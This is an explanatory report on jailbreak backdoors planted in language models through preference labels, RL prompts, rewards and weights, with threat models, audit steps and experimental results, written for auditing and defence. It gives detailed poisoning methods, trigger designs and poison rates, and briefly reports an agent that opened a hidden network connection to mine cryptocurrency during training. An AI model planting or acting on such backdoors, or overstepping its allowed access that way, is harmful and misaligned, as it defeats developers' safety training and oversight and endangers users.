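# Jailbreak Backdoors Planted in Language Models through Reinforcement Learning: Attacks, Testing and Defence

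## How models are trained with rewards, and what a jailbreak backdoor is

A jailbreak backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone puts into a language model during training. The model refuses harmful requests as usual unless the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as a particular word, in which case it complies. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method to make models helpful and safe, but an attacker can also use it to plant a backdoor or strengthen one planted earlier by other means.

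### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model continues text well but is poor at answering questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that follows a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Such a model also does not reliably refuse harmful requests.

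Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model the question-and-answer format. People, or now more often other models, write answers to a large set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers token by token. The answers come entirely from outside the model being trained, and training raises the probability of whatever text they contain.

The next stage is preference training, in which people compare answers instead of writing them. The classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the recipe that most later work started from, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. It used some 13,000 prompts for SFT and another 33,000 for comparisons, in which a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The reinforcement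 learning used a last set of 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels, because a reward model trained on the comparisons scored the answers.

Models also learn to refuse harmful requests during preference training. Labellers write prompts that invite harmful behaviour and mark the less harmful of two answers as better, and the model learns to produce more answers like it.

### The reward model and the objective

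A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. To train it, developers take pairs in which a person chose one answer, $y_c$, and rejected the other, $y_r$, and they minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. If both answers score the same, that probability is 50% and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen answer is two points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the score of the answer labelled as chosen relative to the other, so swapping the two labels makes training favour the other answer.

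Honest labellers also produce noisy labels. In the InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so ordinary preference data already contain many labels that another careful person would have reversed.

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for a version of the language model, $\pi$, that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

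The left-hand term is the average score of the model's own answers. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, which is a coefficient $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the SFT model. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained to maximise its scores without a penalty ends up producing badly written answers that still score well.

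InstructGPT pursued this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer and the reward model scores it. A separate network predicts the score to expect, and the advantage $A$ measures how far the result beat or missed that prediction. PPO then maximises, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. A positive $A$ makes the token more likely and a negative $A$ makes it less likely. The clipping limits the step: with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a good token earns nothing further once its probability has risen by a fifth. But that limit applies to one batch of answers, and the next batch starts from the new model. Over a long run small steps can add up to a large change, and the KL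 penalty is the term that holds back the total.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, usually called DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO uses the same pairwise loss as the reward model, but scores each answer by how much more likely it has become than it was under the reference model. In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, and the model generates none during training. It still learns from the same preference labels, so false labels corrupt its training as directly as they corrupt a reward model's.

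For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a rule or program that checks the answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert notes that many teams drop the KL penalty in these runs, partly because a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is often no penalty limiting how much the model changes overall. Several developers also now train separate specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then combine their skills by training one final model to learn from all of them. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten. Each specialist adds training runs that an auditor has to account for.

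### Four answers to one prompt

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It drops PPO's prediction network. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's advantage is its score relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

These advantages go into the same clipped expression as in PPO, averaged over the group, with the KL penalty subtracted:

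$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Suppose the model writes four answers and a checker gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely, including tokens that had nothing to do with the outcome.

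When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a simpler formula gives the same number. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives that a correct answer's advantage is the square root of the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, here $\sqrt{3/1}$. Correct answers are therefore reinforced more strongly when they are rarer. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers to each question, so a single correct answer among them would get an advantage of $\sqrt{63}$, nearly 8.

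If all four answers get the same score, each score equals the mean, so all four advantages are zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The scores then contribute nothing to the update, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the model. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this happens whether the answers are all right or all wrong, and that loss curves and accuracy figures can look stable in the meantime. To avoid this, many teams train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

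### What rewards can and cannot strengthen

The content of an answer enters these formulas only through its score. Giving a score of 1 to instructions for a crime makes such instructions more likely, just as giving 1 to a correct proof makes such proofs more likely. DeepSeekMath says that current methods "fully TRUST" the reward signal, and cites a carefully annotated mathematics dataset in which roughly a fifth of the labels were wrong. The paper was concerned with accidental errors, but deliberately wrong scores affect the update in the same way.

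PPO and GRPO reinforce answers that the model itself has written, so a reward can strengthen a behaviour only after it has appeared in the sampled answers. If a behaviour appears once in a thousand answers, a group of four answers will contain an example about 0.4% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6% of the time. If it appears once in a million, even a group of 64 will almost never contain one.

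*DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence that this limit matters. After reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion parameters did better when the researchers took the most common of several answers, but it was no more likely to include a correct answer among them. Training had apparently made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had used familiar questions and plain sampling. The model was also small and its training run short by today's standards. A longer run can progress in stages, since each update changes what the model samples next. Lambert expects the view that such training draws out what is already there to hold mainly for lighter recipes.

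The training signal also depends on how the algorithm computes the advantage. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) attributes the missing signal to the way GRPO compares each answer with its own group. If the algorithm instead scores answers against a fixed reference, with +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, a group of failures does produce an update. The update makes those failures less likely, which on average raises the chance of a success, though it doesn't help an answer that the model had no chance of producing.

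If a model refuses a harmful request in every sampled answer, the reinforcement learning algorithm has no compliance to reward. The model must first comply in some samples, perhaps because its refusal training was weak or because an earlier training stage introduced the compliance. SFT and DPO do not have this limit, since the training set supplies the answers. An auditor of a suspect run therefore needs to ask what assigned the scores and where the first compliant answers could have come from.

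### Backdoors, triggers and jailbreaks

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or other feature. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into two stages: injection, when the attacker trains the model to link the trigger to the behaviour, and activation, when somebody uses the trigger on the finished model. The triggers it lists include misspellings, whole sentences, grammatical patterns, changes of punctuation, topics, archaic styles and sequences of turns in a conversation. It describes triggers based on grammar, meaning or style as stealthier than the others. A filter that looks for strange strings would miss these stealthier triggers.

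A jailbreak backdoor switches off a model's refusals, either for any harmful request or for a wide class of them. Many other backdoors have a narrower effect, such as making a model speak badly of one company. Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted the first jailbreak backdoor that worked on arbitrary requests. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, they compare its trigger to "sudo", the command that gives a computer user an administrator's powers.

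A jailbreak backdoor is different from a jailbreak prompt, which is a wording that gets a harmful answer out of a model nobody has tampered with. People find such prompts by hand or by automated search, and one that works on an open model sometimes works on a closed one too. A backdoor's trigger works only because the model's training was poisoned. When Rando and Tramèr added their trigger word to prompts for models trained on clean data, the answers became no more harmful.

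Someone who can train a model can also remove all its refusals without using a trigger, but the first person to send it a harmful request will notice. A jailbreak backdoor is harder to achieve because the model must comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present and still refuse them when it is absent. *BI-GRPO* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the harmful answers should be coherent enough to be useful, which counting refusals does not measure.

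The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. It has to be measured both with and without the trigger. Given 100 harmful requests, a backdoored model might comply with 3 without the trigger and 96 with it, while a model stripped of its refusals would comply with about 96 both times. These two rates can't distinguish a backdoor from a jailbreak prompt, because a string that jailbreaks any model would also raise an untouched model's compliance from 3 to 96. Telling them apart requires the same test on a clean model, one trained in the same way but without the poisoned data. If the string has no effect on the clean model, the poisoned training caused the behaviour.

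The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on the judge. Ji and colleagues used one classifier for unsafe answers and another for answers that follow the harmful instruction, and the two can disagree. The starting rate also varies between models. On one set of harmful prompts, before any attack, they recorded unsafe answers 1.1% of the time from Llama-2-7b-chat and 29.0% of the time from Qwen2.5-7b-instruct. An ASR of 10% without the trigger would therefore be a sign of damage in the Llama model but would look like an improvement in the Qwen model.

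## Who could plant a backdoor: attackers, access and exposure

An assessment starts with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can change. The aim of a jailbreak backdoor is fixed, so most of the auditor's work is finding out who supplied each label, prompt, score and weight file used to produce the finished model. The table lists five positions from which an attacker could plant a backdoor, or prepare one for later reinforcement learning (RL) to strengthen. One person can hold several of these positions, and an outsider who breaks into a supplier's systems gains the supplier's access.

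| Position | Can change | Out of reach | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator or user who supplies preferences | Which answer counts as better and, in some projects, the prompts | Other people's labels, the training code, the KL penalty | Stored comparisons, with the labeller's identity if the developer kept it |
| Supplier of RL prompts | Training prompts and their reference answers | The checker, the algorithm, the answers the model samples | The poisoned prompts, and harmful text in the sampled answers |
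| Person who controls the reward or the training run | Scores and, with full control, the prompts, settings and saved weights | Data from earlier stages, tests that others run later | Reward code, settings and logs, unless the attacker can edit them |
| Publisher of modified weights | The weights and the files bundled with them | The downstream team's data, rewards and later training | Differences from the original weights, if a trusted original exists |
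| Person who poisons data before RL begins | Pretraining or SFT examples, or the starting checkpoint | RL data, reward, training code and logs | Poisoned examples in the earlier data, and new behaviour during RL |

### What each position allows

A labeller has the least access of the five, since a developer can train on thousands of judgements without giving the people who made them access to the model. RLHF projects often collect these judgements from many people by design, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rando and Tramèr's attacker was a labeller.

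A supplier of RL prompts could plant a backdoor without falsifying any scores. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who slips extra prompts into a training set without tampering with the checker. Each poisoned prompt ties an ordinary task to a harmful request, so that the model earns the reward for the task only when it also complies with the request. They added 200 of these prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems. The checker still scores the task answers correctly, so an audit of it would find nothing wrong. The attacker can't write the model's answers, so the method depends on the model complying in some of its samples.

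An attacker who controls the whole training run avoids most of these limits. Ji and colleagues studied an attacker who held the model's weights, wrote the reward and removed the KL penalty. Honest teams often remove the penalty too, so its absence is not suspicious in itself. Someone who maintains only the checker can change scores but not the other settings. In either case, the reward code is valuable evidence, provided the attacker could not rewrite it afterwards. If the team saved the model's answers, an auditor can also rescore them with a trusted checker and compare the results with the logged rewards.

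According to Ji and colleagues, an attacker who has modified a model can either post its weights on an open platform or keep them and sell access through an API. Other developers then build on the model and inherit the backdoor without knowing it. API customers are less able to investigate because they don't have the weights to compare with those of an original model.

Behaviour that looks like a backdoor in a test may also come from files packaged with the model rather than from its weights. In July 2026, MITRE, a US non-profit, added an entry to *ATLAS* (2026), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, for tampering with the chat templates, tokenizer settings and similar files that some formats package with a model. Such files can insert hidden instructions into a prompt, so an auditor should repeat the test with a trusted template before concluding that someone poisoned the training.

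The attacker who acts before RL has to rely on someone else's training run. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker no access to the RL data, the reward, the training code or the logs. The poisoned examples taught a model to forward the user's question to a server that the attacker ran. The server returned correct answers, so honest RL rewarded the model for calling it. This needed several conditions:

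- The training environment allowed outgoing network connections.
- The RL run used public datasets.
- The earlier data partly resembled the RL data.
- The server stayed online throughout.

The researchers think an attacker would find it hard in practice to both poison earlier data and control a server that the victim's run can reach.

That backdoor leaked data and did not switch off refusals. Lai and colleagues expect RL to strengthen a planted behaviour only if the behaviour earns more reward than the alternatives. A reward that favours compliance could therefore strengthen a jailbreak backdoor, but a checker that scores only mathematics would give the backdoor no advantage. The result does not show that ordinary mathematics training would strengthen a jailbreak backdoor.

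Keeping the model and data secret offers limited protection. Guo and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know the target's architecture, and prepared the poisoned prompts with other open models. In Lai and colleagues' study, the attacker never saw the victim's RL data and used public datasets to estimate its likely contents.

### How exposure arises in practice

Zhou and colleagues identify public datasets and downloadable pretrained models as two commonly exploited routes. An attacker can upload either, and developers use both for fine-tuning. A dataset can also change after publication. Some large collections are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers buying the domains behind them and replacing the content. Publishers can guard against this by posting a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the data change. Developers can use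 the hash to confirm that they received what the publisher posted, but that data may already have been poisoned.

Outsourced labelling lets people the developer may never meet influence the training data. MITRE notes that private datasets often require outside labelling services and that an attacker can poison a dataset by modifying the labels such a service produces. If a developer trains on user ratings from a chat product, anyone with an account may be able to influence the data. Users also write the prompts, so they control both the words that might serve as a trigger and the rating attached to them.

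Developers also rent training platforms. Lai and colleagues trained one of their models on Tinker, a hosted training service. The operator runs the updates and stores the weights, so the operator, or anyone who breaks in, could alter the run. Teams that train on their own machines face a smaller version of this risk. MITRE describes intruders moving through a company's network towards its model registries, experiment trackers and training pipelines, and lists attacks on the software packages that developers install.

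Third-party RL environments combine kinds of access that the table treats separately. An environment typically packages tasks, tools and a scoring program, so its vendor can influence both prompts and rewards. Lai and colleagues report that environments for training agents routinely allow network access and shell commands, while developers leave much of the model's behaviour during training unmonitored. A team that reviews only the task descriptions would miss a change to the scoring program.

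### How the official taxonomies classify these routes

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers partly by what each can control. An attacker with "training data control" can insert or modify training samples, including preference data, RL prompts and data from earlier training. An attacker with "model control" can modify the model's parameters, as can a publisher of altered weights or anyone with full control of a training run. Someone who can change only the reward fits neither definition well. The report mentions scoring among the outside services that AI developers depend on, but its index has no separate entry for poisoned rewards or poisoned RL prompts.

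The index also groups attacks by the attacker's goal. It lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy, and only prompt injection under misuse. But a jailbreak backdoor fits NIST's definition of enabling misuse, which is getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on it. An auditor who searches only under misuse will miss the entry on backdoor poisoning.

ATLAS is organised by technique, and its July 2026 version matches the five positions more closely. Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) includes altered labels and manipulated feedback as well as added samples. Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) covers changes to the weights and "otherwise interfering with its training process", which is broad enough to include a malicious reward. Separate entries cover how poisoned material reaches a developer. If an attacker posts a poisoned set of mathematics prompts and a developer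 trains on it, an incident report would need the entries for publishing poisoned artifacts (AML.T0115), compromising the AI supply chain (AML.T0010) and poisoning training data.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, uses a single broad category, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. It warns that poisoning can plant backdoors, which can be hard to test for. The category is useful for putting the risk on a checklist, but it doesn't help an auditor decide which supplier to investigate.

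### The record of real cases

Researchers ran the RL attacks described above as experiments on models they had trained themselves. A starting point for evidence of use outside research is MITRE's maturity ratings, which have three levels. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as meaning that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a staged exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

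In July 2026 MITRE rated Poison AI Model as Demonstrated, and rated Training Data Poisoning and the publishing of poisoned models as Realized. The two Realized entries are much wider than the subject here, since Training Data Poisoning also covers predictive systems such as classifiers, and the entry on publishing poisoned models includes model files that carry malicious code. The ratings therefore neither establish nor rule out that anyone has used RL to plant a jailbreak backdoor in a deployed model. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so the ratings may have changed since.

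In 2023, researchers at Mithril Security showed how easily a poisoned model can reach a public hub. They altered an open model so that it returned a false fact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. PromptRiskDB, an online database of AI threats, lists the case, known as PoisonGPT, as an exercise. Returning a false fact is a much narrower effect than switching off refusals.

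Two accidents suggest that developers could overlook behaviour introduced by RL. Lai and colleagues cite ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, which opened a hidden network connection during RL and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Monitoring of the training run missed this, and it was discovered through alerts from the cloud provider's firewall. Lai and colleagues also cite a deployed model's odd behaviour involving goblins, which OpenAI traced to a reward signal. The problem had gone unnoticed until a leaked system prompt drew public attention. Neither case involved an attacker or a secret trigger. A backdoor would be harder to spot because ordinary use would not reveal it, so a lack of public cases would be only weak evidence that none exist.

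### A worked example

Suppose a team downloads an open-weight chat model from a hub. The team buys preference comparisons from a labelling company and uses them to train a reward model for RLHF. It then runs GRPO on a public set of 8,000 mathematics problems. It writes its own answer checker and trains on its own machines.

| Position | Status | Evidence that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator or user | Open | Independent relabelling of every comparison that involves a harmful request |
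| Supplier of RL prompts | Open | A screen of all 8,000 problems for content unrelated to mathematics |
| Controller of the reward or run | Partly closed: staff and software suppliers remain | Reviewed code, protected change records, and logged rewards that match a recalculation |
| Publisher of modified weights | Open | A match with the original developer's checksum, which rules out tampering by anyone who re-uploaded the files |
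| Person who poisons data before RL | Open | Complete records of the original developer's pretraining and SFT data |

Random checks would not be enough for the preference data. If an attacker had reversed 1% of the labels, a random sample of 300 comparisons would contain about three of them. At the InstructGPT labellers' 27% rate of disagreement, those three would be hidden among about 80 honest disagreements. The team would do better to focus on comparisons that involve harmful requests, where a preference for the harmful answer stands out, and to keep labeller identities so that it can see whether suspicious labels share a source.

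The mathematics prompts are easier to check, because a set of 8,000 problems is small enough to screen in full and harmful requests of the kind Guo and colleagues used do not belong in it. If the team finds none and keeps a record of the search, it has good evidence that the prompts were not poisoned in that way, though the search may miss other kinds of poisoning.

The downloaded model is the hardest part to rule out as the source of a backdoor. A checksum does not show whether the original developer is trustworthy, and the team is unlikely to obtain that developer's full training data. Testing the model before training is also of limited help. Lai and colleagues' planted behaviour appeared in at most 0.2% of answers before RL, and at that rate a test of 500 prompts would miss it about 37% of the time. Running the mathematics training without network access would block the attack they tested,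 because the model could not reach the attacker's server, but it would not stop a jailbreak backdoor already in the weights, which needs no outside connection.

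## Poisoned preference labels and reward models

A dishonest labeller can try to plant a jailbreak backdoor by writing harmful requests that contain a secret trigger and marking the more harmful of two answers as the better one. All other comparisons are labelled honestly. In the original experiment, a few hundred false labels were enough to corrupt the reward model, but it took about ten times as many for the backdoor to pass to the language model during PPO.

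### From a false label to a hidden behaviour

An honest comparison teaches the reward model to score a safe answer $y_s$ above a harmful answer $y_h$. A poisoned comparison teaches the opposite order, but only for prompts that contain the trigger $t$. If the attack works, both orders hold at once:

$$r(x,\, y_s) > r(x,\, y_h) \quad\text{and}\quad r(x+t,\, y_s) < r(x+t,\, y_h).$$

The reward model can fit both the honest and the poisoned labels because honest labellers don't use the trigger, so nothing in the data contradicts the poisoned comparisons. Ordinary labelling mistakes aren't set apart by a trigger. The InstructGPT labellers disagreed about 27% of the time, but no single word marked the prompts they disagreed on.

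The attacker takes no part in the PPO stage. The language model answers a prompt that contains the trigger, and the reward model scores the answer. Because the poisoned labels reversed the ranking for such prompts, a harmful answer gets a high score and PPO makes it more likely. On prompts without the trigger, the same reward model still scores safe answers higher.

*BadGPT* (2023) presented the first backdoor attack on the reinforcement learning stage of a language model's training and tested it on a single benchmark model. According to Guo and colleagues, another early attack, RankPoison, made a model's answers much longer when particular behaviours were triggered. Both attacks had much narrower aims than switching off refusals for any request.

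### Rando and Tramèr's experiment

Collecting new human labels would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker by altering an existing dataset. They used Anthropic's harmlessness data, about 42,500 conversations in which a person had picked the less harmful of two answers. In a random share of these, they added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, and tested each on about 2,200 comparisons, with and without the trigger. The table gives each model's accuracy, which is how often it gave the higher score to the answer the original labeller preferred.

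| Share of data poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

If the trigger made the ranking random, accuracy would be 50%. If it completely reversed the ranking of a model that is normally right 73% of the time, accuracy would be 27%. So poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, tilted the 7B model's ranking towards harmful answers, and poisoning 5% reversed it almost completely. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed within two points of the clean models, so a developer who tested the reward model only on ordinary comparisons would see nothing wrong.

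As the share of poisoned data rose, the reward models also scored harmful answers above safe ones by wider margins, which gives PPO a stronger signal. The choice of trigger made little difference at this stage, as six other strings, one of them a single token, gave similar results. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only those on one topic, worked about as well as poisoning at random.

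The language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO with the poisoned 7B reward models, then tested the resulting chat models on 224 prompts, each with and without the trigger. They removed the trigger from the prompts before a clean reward model scored the answers, so that only the answers could affect the scores. The backdoor appeared when they poisoned 5% of the data and grew stronger at 10%. The 13B chat model was no more resistant than the 7B one. On prompts without the trigger, the answers remained as harmless on average as before.

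The standard attack failed with 3% of the data poisoned, but either of two changes made it work. One was to poison only conversations about murder, choosing the most harmful ones. This backdoor worked well on that topic but carried over poorly to others. The other was to run PPO for a second epoch, or another pass through the prompts. This backdoor was weaker than the one produced by a single epoch at 5%, even though the model saw more poisoned prompts. Rando and Tramèr took this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees.

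They thought poisoning 5% of the labels was probably impractical for a real attacker, but that depends on how the developer organises the labelling. If 40 people, about the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, divide the work equally, two of them supply 5% of the labels. Those two would have to poison every label they produced, which would leave a conspicuous pattern if the developer had recorded who produced each label.

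Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models on the poisoned data with SFT alone. Even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the backdoor did not generalise to unseen prompts and topics, so they concluded that the reinforcement learning stage makes it universal. The comparison does not fully isolate that stage, because the SFT data for their main models also contained the poisoned conversations. They write that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but a 2026 experiment that poisoned only the reward model, at a rate of 5%, failed to plant a backdoor.

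### Why the second stage resists

The attacker chooses some of the prompts for PPO but does not write or score the answers. The attack therefore depends on the language model complying in some of its samples, and even then the KL penalty limits the shift towards compliance.

More poison helps the attacker by making the reward model favour harmful answers by a wider margin and by putting more triggered prompts into the PPO run. Raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 5% increases the share of prompts containing the trigger from one in 200 to one in 20, which gives the model many more chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to tolerate noisy labels. If so, only the language model has this tolerance, since 212 false labels were enough to change the reward model's ranking.

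Their result rests on several assumptions about the developer:

- PPO uses the same prompts as the reward model's training.
- Nobody checks the labels for sabotage.
- The same person writes a prompt and ranks the answers to it.

The first assumption is crucial because if a developer takes the PPO prompts from a separate source, the trigger may never appear during reinforcement learning, and the language model would then get no direct training on how to respond to it. If one person wrote each prompt and another labelled the responses, a lone attacker could no longer attach a false label to their own trigger. Rando and Tramèr note that Anthropic did not explore such a split because a single annotator per prompt gave good results.

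Searching the data for harmful prompts would not expose the attack, because harmlessness datasets contain them by design. The simulation used answers from Anthropic's models, so an attacker who labelled the target model's own answers might get better or worse results. Some of the trained models also produced degenerate text, which makes it harder to measure how useful the backdoor would be.

### How much poison DPO needs

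Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that DPO, which has no sampling stage, is much easier to poison than methods that have one, but only if the attacker can choose which comparisons to alter.

They used the same Anthropic data and the same combination of trigger and swapped labels, and trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters each. In one version they poisoned comparisons at random. In another, they first trained a clean copy of the target model and used it to find the comparisons with the most influence on training. GPT-4 then rated the answers to 200 prompts for harmfulness, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. These are the average ratings for Llama 2 with the trigger present, after five epochs:

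| Share of data poisoned | Random comparisons | Selected comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The paper's headline result is that altering a selected 0.5% of the preference comparisons did as much damage as altering 4% at random. The 0.5% figure fits Llama 2 best. For Mistral and Gemma, the attack had to alter about 1% to come close to or exceed the effect of 4% random poisoning, as measured by a clean reward model.

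With random poisoning, DPO needed about 4% to 5% of the data to be poisoned, roughly the same as PPO. A direct comparison of the two methods at 10% random poisoning also gave similar results. Removing the reinforcement learning stage therefore did not by itself reduce the amount of poisoned data needed.

Selection helps because some false labels influence DPO far more than others. DPO changes the model more on pairs it currently ranks wrongly than on pairs it already ranks correctly. Under PPO, Rando and Tramèr gained little from selecting the most harmful conversations. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that learning in two stages, first a reward model and then a policy, weakens the influence of any single label.

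An ordinary labeller could not easily carry out the selective attack, which requires the full dataset and a cleanly trained copy of the target model. A copy of a different model is a poor substitute because the most influential comparisons differ between models. The top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 barely overlapped with either. An insider at the developer, or someone who supplies a whole dataset for a known open model, is a more plausible attacker.

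The backdoor grew stronger when the developer trained for more epochs or used a smaller $\beta$, the coefficient that keeps the model near its reference. When the researchers swapped labels without adding a trigger, they had to alter 25% of the data even when they selected which examples to alter, which had about the same effect as altering 50% at random. Without a trigger, the false labels conflict with correct labels on the same kinds of prompt.

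Even in DPO, a model that learns the poisoned preference will not necessarily write the harmful answer. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs for two models. Training raised the share of poisoned pairs in which the model ranked the attacker's answer first from 6.5% to 98.7% for a Pythia model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model. But on new prompts, the models wrote the answers the attacker wanted much less often than these figures suggest.

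The DPO loss may explain this, because it depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. Suppose training makes the chosen answer half as likely as before and the rejected answer a hundredth as likely. The loss falls, although the model is now less likely to write either answer. An auditor who tests only which answer a model ranks higher could therefore overestimate a backdoor. The test should also include answers that the model generates itself.

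### Differences between models and triggers

Most of these experiments covered two or three models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. One task poisoned 3% of a dataset so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen company, politician or political topic. Another poisoned 5% of a different dataset so that a trigger would make the answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. Every poisoned model was compared with a clean one.

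Vulnerability varied widely between models. In the first task, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b and 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase grew from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. A result for one model therefore does not reliably predict the result for another, even within the same family.

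Small increases in poisoned data had large effects. In a relationship fitted for Llama-3-8b and one company name, each additional percentage point of poisoned data roughly quadrupled the rate at which the model mentioned the name. This growth must level off before the rate reaches 100%, and Fu and colleagues measured it only for name insertion and only up to 5% poisoned data.

A separate test on Llama-2-7b came closer to a jailbreak backdoor. The trigger lowered a safety score by 22.7 points relative to the clean model, while the score changed by less than one point without the trigger. Four alternatives to DPO reduced the drop only modestly, to between 15.9 and 22.2 points. The drop was 19.4 points with one of them, rDPO, which is designed to cope with mislabelled pairs. Fu and colleagues did not test PPO, so their results cannot show whether DPO needs less poison than PPO.

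They also found that poisoning SFT data worked better than poisoning preference data. Average success at inserting names in Llama-3-8b rose from 43 to 95 points. Rando and Tramèr found that SFT alone did not produce a general backdoor, but for a different task. Adding a fixed name to an answer is a narrow behaviour that a model can copy from examples, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on harmful requests the model has never seen.

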